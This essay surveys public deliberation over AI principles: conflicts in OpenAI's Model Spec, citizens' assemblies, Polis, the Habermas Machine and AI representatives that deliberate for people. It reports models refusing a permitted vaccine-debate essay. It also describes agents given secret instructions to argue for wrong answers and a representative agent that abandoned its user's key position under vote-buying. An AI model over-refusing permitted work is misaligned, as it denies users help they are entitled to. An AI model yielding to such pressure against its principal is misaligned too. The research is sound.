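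When all five models fail together, Zhang and colleagues suspect the Spec more than the models, and they found several kinds of fault in it. Some principles contradict each other. The Spec asked models to assume users have good intentions and also to avoid giving dangerous help, so when a request might come from a researcher or from someone who means harm, either helping or refusing breaks one of the two. Other principles use words that people interpret differently. OpenAI's models gave opposite advice on whether a business should charge less in poorer regions, and the judges found both answers broke the rule about taking an objective point of view.

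A principle can also be too coarse to distinguish a good answer from a poor one. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every model refused to explain how to make a gun. Only some also suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves, but the judges passed every response.

The three judges had trouble with the Spec too, with each pair agreeing only 68% to 77% of the time. In one case, a parent wanted a home science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change. One judge passed the answer because everything in the curriculum was true, while another failed it because leaving out established theories made it inaccurate. The judges disagreed about what the Spec required, so better training would not have resolved this.

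Developers have since replaced all of these models, and OpenAI has rewritten the Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports broad improvement in how well the company's newer models comply. It also explains why they still fall short. Training can lag behind changes to the text or accidentally teach unintended behavior, no training covers every situation, and a model can learn the right answers for the wrong reasons and then fail in new situations.

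OpenAI agrees that text alone cannot settle every case, and compares the Spec to a constitution, which needs something like case law to fill in the rest. Judges, though, make case law in public, and the losing side can usually appeal. When a model resolves a conflict between two principles in a private conversation, it usually sets no precedent and nobody else finds out.

### Detailed rules or general values

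One remedy is to write more detailed principles. *C3AI* cites research that found that a few general principles about the good of humanity were enough to make a model relatively harmless, while specific ones gave finer control over its behaviour. But a longer list takes longer to agree on and creates more possible conflicts. The 95 ideas in the public's constitution form 4,465 pairs, and an assembly spending ten minutes on each would need about 744 hours.

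OpenAI went the other way in October 2026, when it reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) notes that the company retired most of its detailed style guidance but kept firm safety boundaries. Many of the other rules are defaults that users and developers can change.

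Five values form only ten pairs, so an assembly could discuss every conflict between two values in an afternoon. But it would struggle to rank the values, because which one should take priority depends on the case. Honesty surely outweighs sparing someone's feelings when the subject is a tumour, but perhaps not when it is a child's drawing.

Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, which compares the old and new versions line by line. Few people would object to any of the five values, but the values often conflict, and many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they don't teach a model what to do in a difficult case. Mowshowitz still considers the document similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice, and contrasts it with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasizes character and virtue more than rules of action and so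 leaves the model even more to work out for itself.

General values do last longer, which helps with the problem of pace. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI left its "red line" principles unchanged in October 2026 and kept the basic order of authority, which puts the company's firm rules above developers' instructions and developers' instructions above users'. Specific guidance has become outdated faster. The Spec used to advise models to show their working before answering a hard calculation, and OpenAI says newer models learn to do that anyway.

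People who write principles for AI therefore face a trade-off between specific rules, which decide more cases but go out of date sooner, and general values, which last longer but leave more decisions to the model. The objection about pace applies to both, because specific rules need frequent deliberation to stay current and general values need someone to deliberate about how to apply them.

OpenAI tries to limit what models do with their extra discretion. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the Spec describes a user about to send an angry email that they might later regret. The model may point this out and help the user reconsider, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. A model that infers what the public would have wanted from principles the public agreed to years earlier runs the same risk on a larger scale.

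### Consent that goes out of date

Agreement to a principle also depends on what people think the principle will govern. When Huang and colleagues reviewed the public's statements in 2023, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not report anything. That was a good reason at the time, but an AI agent that can send email could now carry out the instruction. Whether it should is one of the more serious questions about such an agent, and the 2023 constitution doesn't cover it because the organisers removed the statement.

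Old principles continue to apply to new kinds of AI systems, which is worse than if they simply left those systems out. A participant who approved "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible" had a chatbot in mind. The same sentence covers an agent that deletes files, spends money or contacts strangers on the user's behalf, and nobody knows whether that participant would still approve. If a written principle is at best an approximation of what people would agree to, it gets less accurate as the systems it governs change.

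OpenAI tries to write its Model Spec for how models should behave zero to three months ahead, and it updates the document partly to account for new capabilities and products. That horizon is much shorter than the few years that might pass before an assembly revisits a principle.

### Who controls revision

OpenAI can update its Spec quickly because it doesn't need anyone else's agreement. Dozens of employees have contributed text, anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final version. People outside the company can comment, and OpenAI says their feedback has led to many changes, but they have no power to require any.

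The Spec includes a principle that a model should control the side effects of its actions and tell people about them. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI moved this principle from the highest level of authority, which users cannot override, to a lower level, which they can. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports an AI model's view that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. The change may well be harmless, but OpenAI could have made it even if an assembly had spent the previous weekend deciding that this protection should be firm.

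When OpenAI surveyed the public in 2025, it said it was less likely to adopt proposals that ranked higher in the Spec's order of authority. The public therefore had the least influence over the rules that users cannot change. OpenAI argues that these rules guard against serious harm and that people who rank answers to single prompts have not seen the evidence. That is a fair criticism of the survey, but it is also a reason to hold an assembly, which gives participants the evidence and time to discuss it.

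### Disagreement about morality

Even a fair process run by a willing developer may not give people good reason to accept what an AI system does. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov raise this problem in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (*AI & Society*, 2025), arguing that everyone the system affects should have such a reason. On controversial moral questions, it could be epistemic, a reason to think the system's answer is right, or political, a reason to go along with the answer even while thinking it wrong, as people accept laws they voted against. Schuster and Kilov examine crowdsourced moral judgments, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Constitutional AI, and conclude that none of them provides either kind of reason.

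A hospital might use a model to help decide which patients get an intensive care bed, under a principle that it should treat people fairly. One family might think fairness means first come, first served, while another thinks it means saving the patient with the most years left to live. Both may have voted for the principle. When the model picks one interpretation, its training on the word "fairly" gives the losing family no reason to think the choice was correct. Their vote also gives them little political reason to accept the choice, since they never agreed to this interpretation.

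Supporters of written principles have a partial answer. Huang and colleagues draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that alignment requires principles that people widely regard as fair, rather than the true moral theory, and that people may accept the outcome of a fair procedure even when they disagree with the principles it produces. The moral graph figures give this some support, at least among participants. But procedural fairness covers only decisions made through the procedure. To help the losing family, the procedure would also have to cover how "fairly" is interpreted, either by including discussion of hospital beds specifically or by giving the family someone to appeal to.

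Another option is to agree on fewer things. Two people who want different styles of answer don't need a common rule if each can set their own, and OpenAI suggests that future work could define several sets of defaults for people with different values. People would then no longer need to resolve many of their disagreements. Separate defaults can't settle who gets the intensive care bed, however, because only one patient can have it.

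### Scheduled revision

The most practical reply to these objections is that agreement on principles does not have to be final. A developer could let a public panel amend its principles at fixed intervals. A citizens' jury takes about 17 weeks, including preparation, so a new one could report every six months. The cost would be trivial for a company with a billion users.

Such a jury still couldn't consider every conflict, but AI can help choose which ones it sees. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers use disagreement among models to find the principles that need clearer wording or more examples. The same search could also set a jury's agenda, with models working through hundreds of thousands of scenarios and passing on the twenty that expose the worst contradictions. Jurors would then discuss real choices, such as what to tell the parent who wants a curriculum without evolution,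 and their decisions could serve as the case law that OpenAI says a written constitution needs. Huang and colleagues also recommend asking people about particular cases, because those who agree on a principle may disagree on how to apply it.

This method cannot find cases in which every model makes the same mistake. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Spec said that no topic was off limits and that models should be willing to present any side of a debate. The method flags a case only when models disagree, so the panel would also need complaints from the public and some cases picked at random.

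A fixed schedule can also be too slow. At the pace Google kept up in the autumn of 2026, it would release about 15 models in six months. Most would raise no new question of principle, but a model newly able to report its users to the police would raise a large one, and it might make thousands of reports before the next jury met. Organisers could add a rule to the schedule that a developer could not turn on certain new abilities until a panel had considered them. Deployment would then wait for deliberation in a few cases, and somebody other than the developer would probably have to decide which ones.

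## Using AI to mediate discussions among more people

People who agree on written principles every few years have no say in between. Another answer to the objection about pace is to keep them involved through AI mediation. Participants still state their own views, consider other people's and decide whether they agree, while AI takes over the jobs that make large discussions expensive, such as facilitating, translating and summarising.

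Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue for this approach in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*. They think AI could ease the trade-off between serious discussion and wide participation by prompting people to reflect on their reasons before they post, grouping and summarising thousands of contributions, and keeping the discussion civil. Each extra participant then requires computing time instead of staff time, and the price of running a model of a given quality has fallen roughly tenfold a year.

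Enríquez and colleagues prefer AI-mediated discussion to liquid democracy, in which people can give their vote to someone they trust, who can then pass it on. They cite an experiment in which delegation did worse than simple majority voting, and they note that delegation changes who decides without improving the reasoning before the vote. They also don't want AI to reach conclusions for people, because people change their minds and come to understand their opponents only by taking part in the discussion.

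Enríquez and colleagues concede that deliberation is "inherently slow" and think nobody can shorten the work of understanding other people without losing what makes it valuable. They want AI to make information easier to get without reducing the time people have to think.

One simple use of AI is to reword what people write or read. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested an assistant that suggested wording for messages in divisive political conversations online. When one person had the assistant, the other reported a better conversation, and both became more willing to let opponents speak. Their policy positions did not change. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes an EU-funded project that simplifies official texts for migrants, older people and people with intellectual disabilities. Between 92% and 96% of the sentences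 it examined in European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying. In one example, a life expectancy of "76.8 years for males" became 77 years for boys. The rounding is harmless there, but it could do harm in a proposed legal limit.

### Mapping opinions with Polis

Polis, the website Huang and colleagues used to collect the public's principles for Claude, performs its main function without a language model. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) explains how Polis processes the votes participants cast on one another's statements.

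The software keeps the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Nobody can vote on everything, so the software chooses which statements to show each person next, and much of the table stays empty. In Huang and colleagues' study, votes filled at most 14% of the table.

Polis fills in each missing vote with the average vote on that statement. It then treats each person as a point in a space with one dimension per statement. It flattens this space into a two-dimensional map, moving the points as little as possible, and divides them into groups so that each point is as close as possible to the centre of its group. Anyone can then see which statements divide the groups and which ones all the groups support.

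Grossi doubts whether each of these steps is fair. Filling the gaps attributes to people opinions they never expressed. The standard flattening method was not designed for yes-or-no votes. A person with unusual views may end up in a group whose centre is far from their own views.

Polis avoids the problem of reading time, because casting 40 votes takes as long in a discussion among a million people as in one among a hundred. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) reports that governments have used Polis for national policymaking in Taiwan and Australia, and that the United Nations has used a similar system, Remesh, in peacebuilding. But participants vote on conclusions and rarely learn the reasons behind them, so *Five dimensions of scaling democratic deliberation* (McKinney and Chwalisz, 2025) classes Polis on its own as opinion mapping rather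 than deliberation.

*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) quotes Polis co-founder Colin Megill, who says that the platform's conversations take people a lot of work to moderate and that the results are often dense. Language models can help with both problems, and they can process whole paragraphs of argument as well as votes.

### The Habermas Machine

Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher, proposed that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree. Researchers mostly at Google DeepMind named an AI mediator after him. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, modelled it on a mediator who meets each party in private and then proposes something all of them might accept. A group of about five people takes roughly 15 minutes to discuss a question, such as whether to lower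 the voting age to 16:

1. Each person has five minutes to write an opinion. The average length was 65 words.
2. A language model drafts many statements that the group might endorse.
3. A second model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes in an election. Its counting method stops two nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote. Participants see the leading drafts and rank them for themselves.
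5. Each person writes a critique of the winning statement. The system drafts revised versions, participants rank those, and they choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, most of them recruited through a crowdsourcing website. To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. They trained these mediators and offered them a generous bonus for every statement that beat the machine's. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time.

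That is a modest advantage over amateurs, and it does not show that the system would beat a professional mediator. The system's statements were also about 20 words longer, though people still endorsed them more strongly once the researchers allowed for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the group's opinions fairly or including the minority view. For keeping pace with AI deployment, the system's speed matters more than the size of this advantage. It wrote a statement in seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes.

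Tessler and colleagues also measured whether groups became less divided. They scored each group by subtracting the minority's percentage from the majority's, so a group of five split four to one scores 60 points and one split three to two scores 20. Scores rose by about eight points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five moves the score by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five groups. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

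Groups that only read and rated each other's opinions showed no such change, so the mediation had an effect that exposure to other views alone did not. But people in these groups did not talk to each other either, so the experiment cannot show how the machine compares with a live conversation. Groups also seemed to converge when a human mediator's statement won, which suggests the procedure may matter more than the AI.

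The system might find agreement by ignoring the minority. Tessler and colleagues estimated how far each statement leaned towards either side. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised statements that followed the critiques. People's own views still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

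The researchers then held a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of 200 people, who discussed nine questions in three one-hour sessions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The virtual assembly took far less time than the Snohomish County assembly, which lasted 40 hours, partly because it left out the fact-finding and expert testimony. Those stages give participants information they lack, which matters a great deal when the subject is a new AI system.

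### Representing disagreement fairly

A single statement that everyone accepts can hide divisions among them. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposed producing a small set of statements that may contradict one another but together represent participants' views in proportion to how many people hold them. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, usually deals with a fixed list of options, but in this approach a language model can write new ones.

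The guarantee they aim for is called balanced justified representation. If *k* statements are to represent *n* people, each statement should represent *n*/*k* of them. The set passes if people can be divided equally among the statements so that no group of *n*/*k* or more people has a common complaint. A group has a common complaint when its members would all rate the same alternative statement at or above some level, and all rate their assigned statements below that level. The alternative can be any statement someone might write.

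Suppose ten residents want five statements about licence-plate cameras, with each statement representing two people. Six residents want the cameras removed and four want them kept under strict limits. Each resident gives full marks to every statement from their own side and none to the rest. Four statements for removal and one for keeping the cameras would fail the test, because the one statement can represent only two of the four residents who want the cameras kept, and the other two are enough people to deserve a statement of their own. Three statements for removal and two for keeping the cameras would pass.

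To build such a set, the software has the model write the statement whose lowest rating among some *n*/*k* people would be as high as possible. It assigns those people to the statement, sets them aside and repeats the process with everyone left. If a group still ended up with a common complaint, one of its members must have been set aside first. The whole group was unassigned when the model wrote that member's statement, so it could have written the one they all wanted. The statement it wrote instead must have been at least as good for everyone assigned to it, including this member, who therefore has no complaint.

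The proof assumes a perfect model, but Boehmer and colleagues also worked out how the guarantee weakens when the model makes mistakes. If its predicted ratings can be wrong by up to β points, and people may like its statements up to δ points less than intended, a group can fall short of the original guarantee by up to 2β + δ points. A model whose predictions are off by at most one point could therefore leave a group two points worse off than it deserves, which is a lot on a seven-point scale. They also proved that no other method could improve on this figure. If the model overlooks some of a statement's possible supporters, the guarantee protects only larger groups.

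For a later version of their paper, Fish and colleagues had 100 Americans write about abortion in August 2024 and used GPT-4o to produce five statements. A new sample of 100 people rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each one so as to make the ratings as high as possible. Eighty-four said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When the researchers instead asked GPT-4o for five representative statements, 78 people said the same of those. The elaborate method did slightly better in this trial, but its main advantage is that people can check the result against a definite standard.

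### How large a group can become

Thousands of people have tried the Habermas Machine, but only in groups of about five. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) describes its predecessor, which had 3,211 participants in groups of four or five. Fish and colleagues combined 100 people's views into one set of five statements. Each statement represented 20 people because the 100 were divided among five statements, not because the model could handle only 20.

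An early version of Fish and colleagues' study used a model with a context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, of 32,000 tokens, so they had to summarise each person's answers to fit everyone in. GPT-4o could take 128,000 tokens. In their 2026 paper on AI mediation, Tessler and colleagues estimate that the largest context windows grew about 1,000-fold between 2022 and 2025. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 could already read a thousand opinions of 65 words each, or 65,000 words in total.

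A million opinions would come to 65 million words, but a model may not need to read them all. Fish and colleagues proved that if people's opinions vary in reasonably regular ways, a random sample is very likely to be enough for proportional representation, and the sample does not have to grow with the population. However, doubling the number of statements from five to ten would require a sample roughly 16 times as large.

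Predicting every participant's ranking is not a serious obstacle either. The Habermas Machine uses one model for everybody and gives it each person's opinion in turn, so 1,000 people and 32 drafts require 32,000 predictions, which is little work for a computer. Accuracy is more of a concern. Tessler and colleagues warn in the 2026 paper that if the model misreads people who write in non-standard English, those people's simulated votes will not reflect what they want. A larger model was not enough to solve this in 2024, when the small model they had trained on people's real rankings did better than the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro without such training. Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4o wrote good statements for like-minded people but had difficulty identifying who they were. Developers have since released far more capable models, which may be better at predicting rankings and identifying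 like-minded people.

Even with better models, the result is still hard to check. A person can compare a statement with five opinions in a few minutes, but cannot easily tell whether a model has fairly summarised a thousand opinions or invented some of them. A statement written so that a thousand people will endorse it may also be too bland to be useful.

Tessler and colleagues suggest merging opinions in stages, though they have not yet tested the scheme. A thousand people would start at 100 virtual tables of ten. The mediator would find common ground at each table, then among the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. This makes checking easier because each person could follow their view through three statements, or six if a million people took part. But a view held by one person at every table would have 100 supporters, enough to fill a cluster, and could still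 disappear at the first stage because each supporter is alone.

### Live discussions with an AI moderator

Organisers can also keep groups small, let people talk to each other, and use AI to run more groups at once. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* reports on Deliberative Polls held in six middle-income countries on Stanford University's online platform. Groups of eight to ten people met by video. The software managed the queue of speakers, encouraged quiet members to talk, intervened when people were rude, and moved the group through the arguments for and against each proposal. Participants took part for about ten hours over two days, including human-moderated sessions in which experts answered their questions.

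Using software to moderate small groups comes closer to ordinary deliberation than Polis or the Habermas Machine does, and it has reached many people. McKinney and Chwalisz report that recent Deliberative Polls have included thousands of participants. In groups of ten, 10,000 participants need 1,000 moderators, which is difficult to provide with human staff but easy with software.

Deliberative Polls also don't have to merge the groups' conclusions, because the organisers survey everyone before and after the discussions and compare the answers. But participants choose among proposals that somebody else has written, as Revel and Pénigaud point out. If a thousand groups wrote their own, a person or an AI model would have to combine them.

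### Whether people can check the mediator

Grossi has a more basic objection to using language models for this. In a democracy, people should be able to repeat the steps that led to a decision, as they can recount ballots. Nobody can do that with a language model, because each answer depends on an enormous number of hidden parameters. Grossi argues that nobody can justify a computation to people who cannot replicate it. For important decisions, Grossi would rather use a simpler algorithm that people can inspect, even if it works less well.

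The objection is strong when officials or companies act on a summary that participants never see, but weaker when participants can reject the result. Nobody can replicate a human facilitator's thinking either, and assemblies manage because members can object to a bad summary. Fish and colleagues propose a similar check called "trust, but verify", in which participants would vote on one another's statements as well as the model's. The organisers would adopt the model's set only if no participant's statement revealed a common complaint. People could then recount the votes, even though they could not reproduce the process by which the model wrote its statements.

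Other critics worry about AI writing the agreement. Enríquez and colleagues favour AI that finds consensus among things people have already said, but fear that AI that writes the consensus could replace deliberation. By that test, Polis is safer than the Habermas Machine. *Toward building deliberative digital media* warns that even showing people an AI's consensus statement may be "leading the witness". Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments wrote their opinions before they saw any draft, which gives them some protection.

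According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe objects on philosophical grounds that Habermas never wanted discussions to aim at consensus, so a machine that searches for the statement most people will endorse may work against the kind of deliberation he had in mind. Generative social choice partly answers this objection, because its output can show that people disagree. Revel and Pénigaud would let such tools guide the public as it makes up its mind, but not make binding decisions.

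### Larger discussions or more of them

Most of this research aims at larger groups. McKinney and Chwalisz argue that size is only one of five ways to scale deliberation:

- Scaling out puts more people in a single process.
- Scaling up takes deliberation to higher levels of government, such as international bodies.
- Scaling across means holding more deliberations on more questions.
- Scaling deep gives them more influence over decisions.
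- Scaling in improves the quality of the discussion.

They fear that focusing only on adding participants will weaken deliberation, because people build trust partly by talking over coffee between sessions, and very large online groups offer few chances for that.

Holding more discussions may help deliberation keep pace with AI more than holding larger ones would. Suppose a million people each spent one hour a year in a panel of 200, the size of the Habermas Machine's virtual assembly. At three questions an hour, the 5,000 panels could discuss 15,000 questions a year, about 20 times the number of deliberations in the OECD's whole collection. Panels this short would best suit narrow questions, such as whether a chatbot should answer a particular kind of request, and organisers would still have to supply evidence where people needed it.

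AI could also shorten the preparation. DemocracyNext, which published McKinney and Chwalisz's paper, has planned an assistant to help organisers with invitation letters, procurement documents and the order of tasks. McKinney and Chwalisz do not expect it to replace the conversations that persuade officials to act on the results. An AI company could still ignore the recommendations, whether it received 35 or 15,000.

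The remaining limit is the participants' own time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediation speeds up the mediator, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Even at 15 minutes a question, someone who wanted a say on ten questions would spend two and a half hours a week. *Habermolt* therefore proposes that an AI representative take part on that person's behalf.

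## Sending AI representatives to deliberate for people

AI mediation still takes up people's time, so supporters of AI representatives want an agent to interview someone once and then argue on their behalf in hundreds of discussions, including some they have never heard of. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys give the example of a tenants' committee about to decide on a rent increase while most tenants are elsewhere.

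Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, suggest trying AI representatives in company votes, because a fund manager who votes for many investors cannot realistically account for all their conflicting wishes. They call these representatives "cheap, instantaneous, scalable, and incorruptible". The first three are plausible, but later experiments cast doubt on whether AI representatives are incorruptible.

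### What makes a representative faithful

The most exact definition of a digital representative comes from Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*. They think it asks too much to require that an agent say whatever the person would have said in every situation, since a person's spelling and tone rarely affect what a group decides. Such a test can also miss how minor errors build up over a discussion, because a small misstatement in the first round may change the draft that everyone else responds to.

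Their definition therefore looks at results. Imagine that a group makes a decision in person, and that the same group then makes it again with agents in place of some or all members. The agents are good representatives if each member can expect to be as satisfied with the second result as with the first. For a set of possible decision procedures, the error is the largest gap that any of them produces:

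error = max over procedures of | expected satisfaction with people − expected satisfaction with agents |

The definition compares the agent's behavior with how the person would have behaved during the discussion, including how they would have responded to other people's arguments. An agent that keeps repeating what it heard in the interview therefore fails if the person would have given way. The definition also has the awkward consequence that any agent perfectly represents someone the procedure ignores, because nothing the agent says can change the result.

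Jarrett and colleagues tested this idea using 1,662 discussions from the research behind the Habermas Machine. They trained language models to write the critique that each participant would make of the mediator's first draft. One participant had supported a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people out of the country. The larger trained model's critique included the same concern, while the smaller model's merely agreed with the draft. When critiques from the trained models replaced people's own, approval of the final statement fell slightly or not at all, but the approval figures were another model's predictions, not participants' ratings. Replacing one person's critique also made little difference to the wording of the statement, whichever model wrote it, apparently because the mediator tends to disregard outliers. Jarrett and colleagues intended their agents for simulating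 discussions and did not propose that the agents take over people's responsibility for decisions.

An agent also knows only what its person has told it, and telling it takes effort. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, use game theory to work out how much people would reveal. In their model, an agent starts from an assumption about people in general and moves towards its own person's view as it learns more:

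agent's position = λ × person's view + (1 − λ) × starting assumption

Here λ runs from 0, when the person reveals nothing, to 1, when they reveal everything. The group's decision is the average of the agents' positions.

Suppose two residents are deciding how strictly to limit licence-plate cameras on a scale from 0 to 100. Their agents start from the AI model's default of 50, and each resident reveals enough for λ to be 0.5. If the residents want 80 and 30, their agents argue for 65 and 40, which gives 52.5, close to the 55 they would have reached in person. If they want 80 and 70, the agents argue for 65 and 60, which gives 62.5 instead of 75. The errors mostly cancel when people's views fall on opposite sides of the default, but add up when they fall on the same side.

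People's incentives make this worse. Chen, Huang and Luo show that people with opposed preferences reveal more, because each wants to stop the other from swaying the decision, while people who agree reveal less because they rely on each other. A community with an unusual shared view could therefore lose the most by sending agents. But Chen, Huang and Luo also find that agents can leave a group better off overall when taking part in person takes a lot of time, even though the decisions fit people's preferences no better on average.

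### How Habermolt works

Low and Duys built Habermolt, the first public website on which AI agents deliberate for their users. By May 2026, its 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations, or about 15 opinions per agent. The paper *Habermolt* describes the website in three parts: representation, aggregation and revision.

Representation is how a person's views enter a deliberation. The agent interviews its user and writes what it learns in a text file called its memory. On a schedule the user chooses, called a "heartbeat", the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those for which it judges it has enough information about the user. It then writes an opinion of two to four sentences. It is instructed to begin with a clear claim, leave out hedges, and say when the memory suggests no clear position. A user can also pick a deliberation and have the agent interview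 them about that topic first.

These interviews seem to make agents' opinions more distinctive. The researchers used software to score how similar in meaning the opinions in each deliberation were, with higher scores for more similar pairs. Opinions that agents wrote from memory alone had an average similarity of 0.745, while those that followed a topic interview averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Opinions were no more distinctive when agents had longer memories or when users ran them on their own software, presumably with a wider range of models.

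The likely explanation, as in Chen, Huang and Luo's formula, is that an agent falls back on the model's assumptions when it knows little about its user's view of a topic. But the evidence is weak. Only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, compared with 766 from memory, and people who sit through an interview may already have more definite views. Similar opinions could also be accurate if the users really do agree.

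Aggregation turns the opinions into one consensus statement. Agents can read every opinion in a deliberation and propose statements, and each agent ranks all the proposals. The website picks a winner by the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. There are no rounds, so when an agent proposes a new statement, the website recounts the votes, placing the statement in the middle of every other agent's ranking until that agent next looks at it.

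*Habermolt* compares this procedure with nine others on ten deliberations. Two AI judges estimated whether each participant would prefer a method's statement to a baseline, which a single model had written in one attempt. The same judges also scored from 1 to 5 how easily an official could act on each statement. "We must prioritise ethical AI" scores 1, while a rule with a named actor, a deadline and an annual audit scores 4. The table shows the two methods at the extremes:

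| Method | Preferred to baseline (GPT judge) | Preferred to baseline (Claude judge) | Actionability (GPT, Claude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's vote among agents | 62% | 93% | 2.2, 1.5 |
| One model told to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9, 2.9 |

The researchers conclude that a group has to give up some representativeness to get a more actionable statement, because naming an actor or a deadline loses some supporters. It is unclear how much support is lost. One judge predicted that participants would widely reject the specific statement, but the other predicted that they would like it almost as much as the statement that won the vote. Vagueness is still a serious fault in rules for AI, and a vote for the most widely acceptable wording could easily leave out a number like the error limit that Snohomish County's assembly argued over.

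### Simulated discussions about AI policy

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), Anthis, Burke and colleagues tested AI representatives that deliberate about AI policy. These "pluralistic agents" interview the people they represent and then discuss a policy in groups of five, each sending one message per round. Another agent, the Policy Writer, drafts the policy and revises it during the discussion. In the early experiments, language models also played the people being represented, who were 368 invented Americans, each with a life story.

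The researchers first ran 1,000 open-ended discussions about rules for AI swarms, groups of AI agents working together. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. Of the 1,000 resulting policies, 916 required a human to approve some kinds of action, but only 35 protected an agent that reported a problem.

The agents passed on some of what their people wanted. The simulated people found the rule they most wanted in 90% of the policies their own groups wrote. But they also found it in 69% of the policies they checked from other groups, which means much of the agreement came from rules that almost any group would have adopted. Human deliberation is usually less smooth. The Snohomish assembly, for example, rejected more than a dozen of its members' proposals.

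To create real conflict, Anthis and colleagues next had agents divide a budget among four priorities, so that more money for one meant less for another. For deepfakes, for example, the priorities were better detection tools, public education, penalties for people who post them, and a right to have them removed. The researchers completed 5,947 of these deliberations in a single experiment. By comparison, DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* (2026) counts just over 1,000 citizens' assemblies and similar processes held worldwide so far.

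The researchers measured each agent's influence by how close the final budget came to the one its person had wanted. They added up the differences between the two budgets, halved the total and subtracted the result from 100. Suppose someone wants to give four priorities 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the money, and the group settles on 25% for each. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40. Half of that is 20, so the budgets are 80% similar. The total is halved because every percentage point taken from one priority goes to another and would otherwise count twice.

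### Influence through instructions

An agent's influence depended partly on how the person it represented told it to behave. Agents gained influence when they wrote longer messages, cooperated less or stated the numbers their person preferred. Speaking later in the round also increased their influence. Telling an agent to argue more analytically made no difference.

Anthis and colleagues repeated the experiment using only Google's Gemini models, and the results show how large these effects are. The first two rows assume that each effect grows steadily across the range tested:

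| Change | Gain in similarity |
|---|---|
| Writing 100 words per message instead of 5 | 3.4 points |
| Lowest setting for cooperation instead of highest | 3.1 points |
| Stating preferred numbers | 2.5 points |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | 1.8 points |

Final budgets were 75% similar to what a person wanted when their agent took part in the discussion and 69% similar when it did not, a difference of about 6 points. The few points gained by writing long messages instead of very short ones were therefore more than half the gain from having an agent take part at all.

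An agent's influence also depended on its model. In the main experiment, agents running Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those running Mistral Large had the least. The strongest and weakest Gemini models differed by only 1.3 points. People who can pay for a better model may therefore have somewhat more influence. But exaggerating a person's preferences did not work better than stating them accurately in either experiment.

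Long arguments can also mislead agents about facts. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had an agent answer test questions after reading the opinions of five others, some of which had secret instructions to argue for a wrong answer. The agent made more mistakes when a single opponent wrote three paragraphs than one sentence, and its accuracy fell sharply once three of the five opposed it. Ko and colleagues used older models such as GPT-4o, but Anthis and colleagues found that longer arguments still had an advantage with much newer ones. The problem may also be harder to notice in a real deliberation, because a budget has no right answer that would show people their agent had been too easily persuaded.

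An agent trained on a person's views may not reflect how strongly the person holds them. Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a Stanford class in which 30 students trained agents to vote for them on shareholder proposals. On ten test proposals, the agents voted as their students would have 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The class then put the agents in a mock legislature, where they could make speeches and buy one another's votes with tokens. One agent switched sides on the proposal its student cared about most. She suspected that she had not given it enough of her personality to hold out under pressure. A stronger model might have done better than the small one the agents ran on, Claude Haiku 4.5, but it would still have needed information about which of her views she would not trade.

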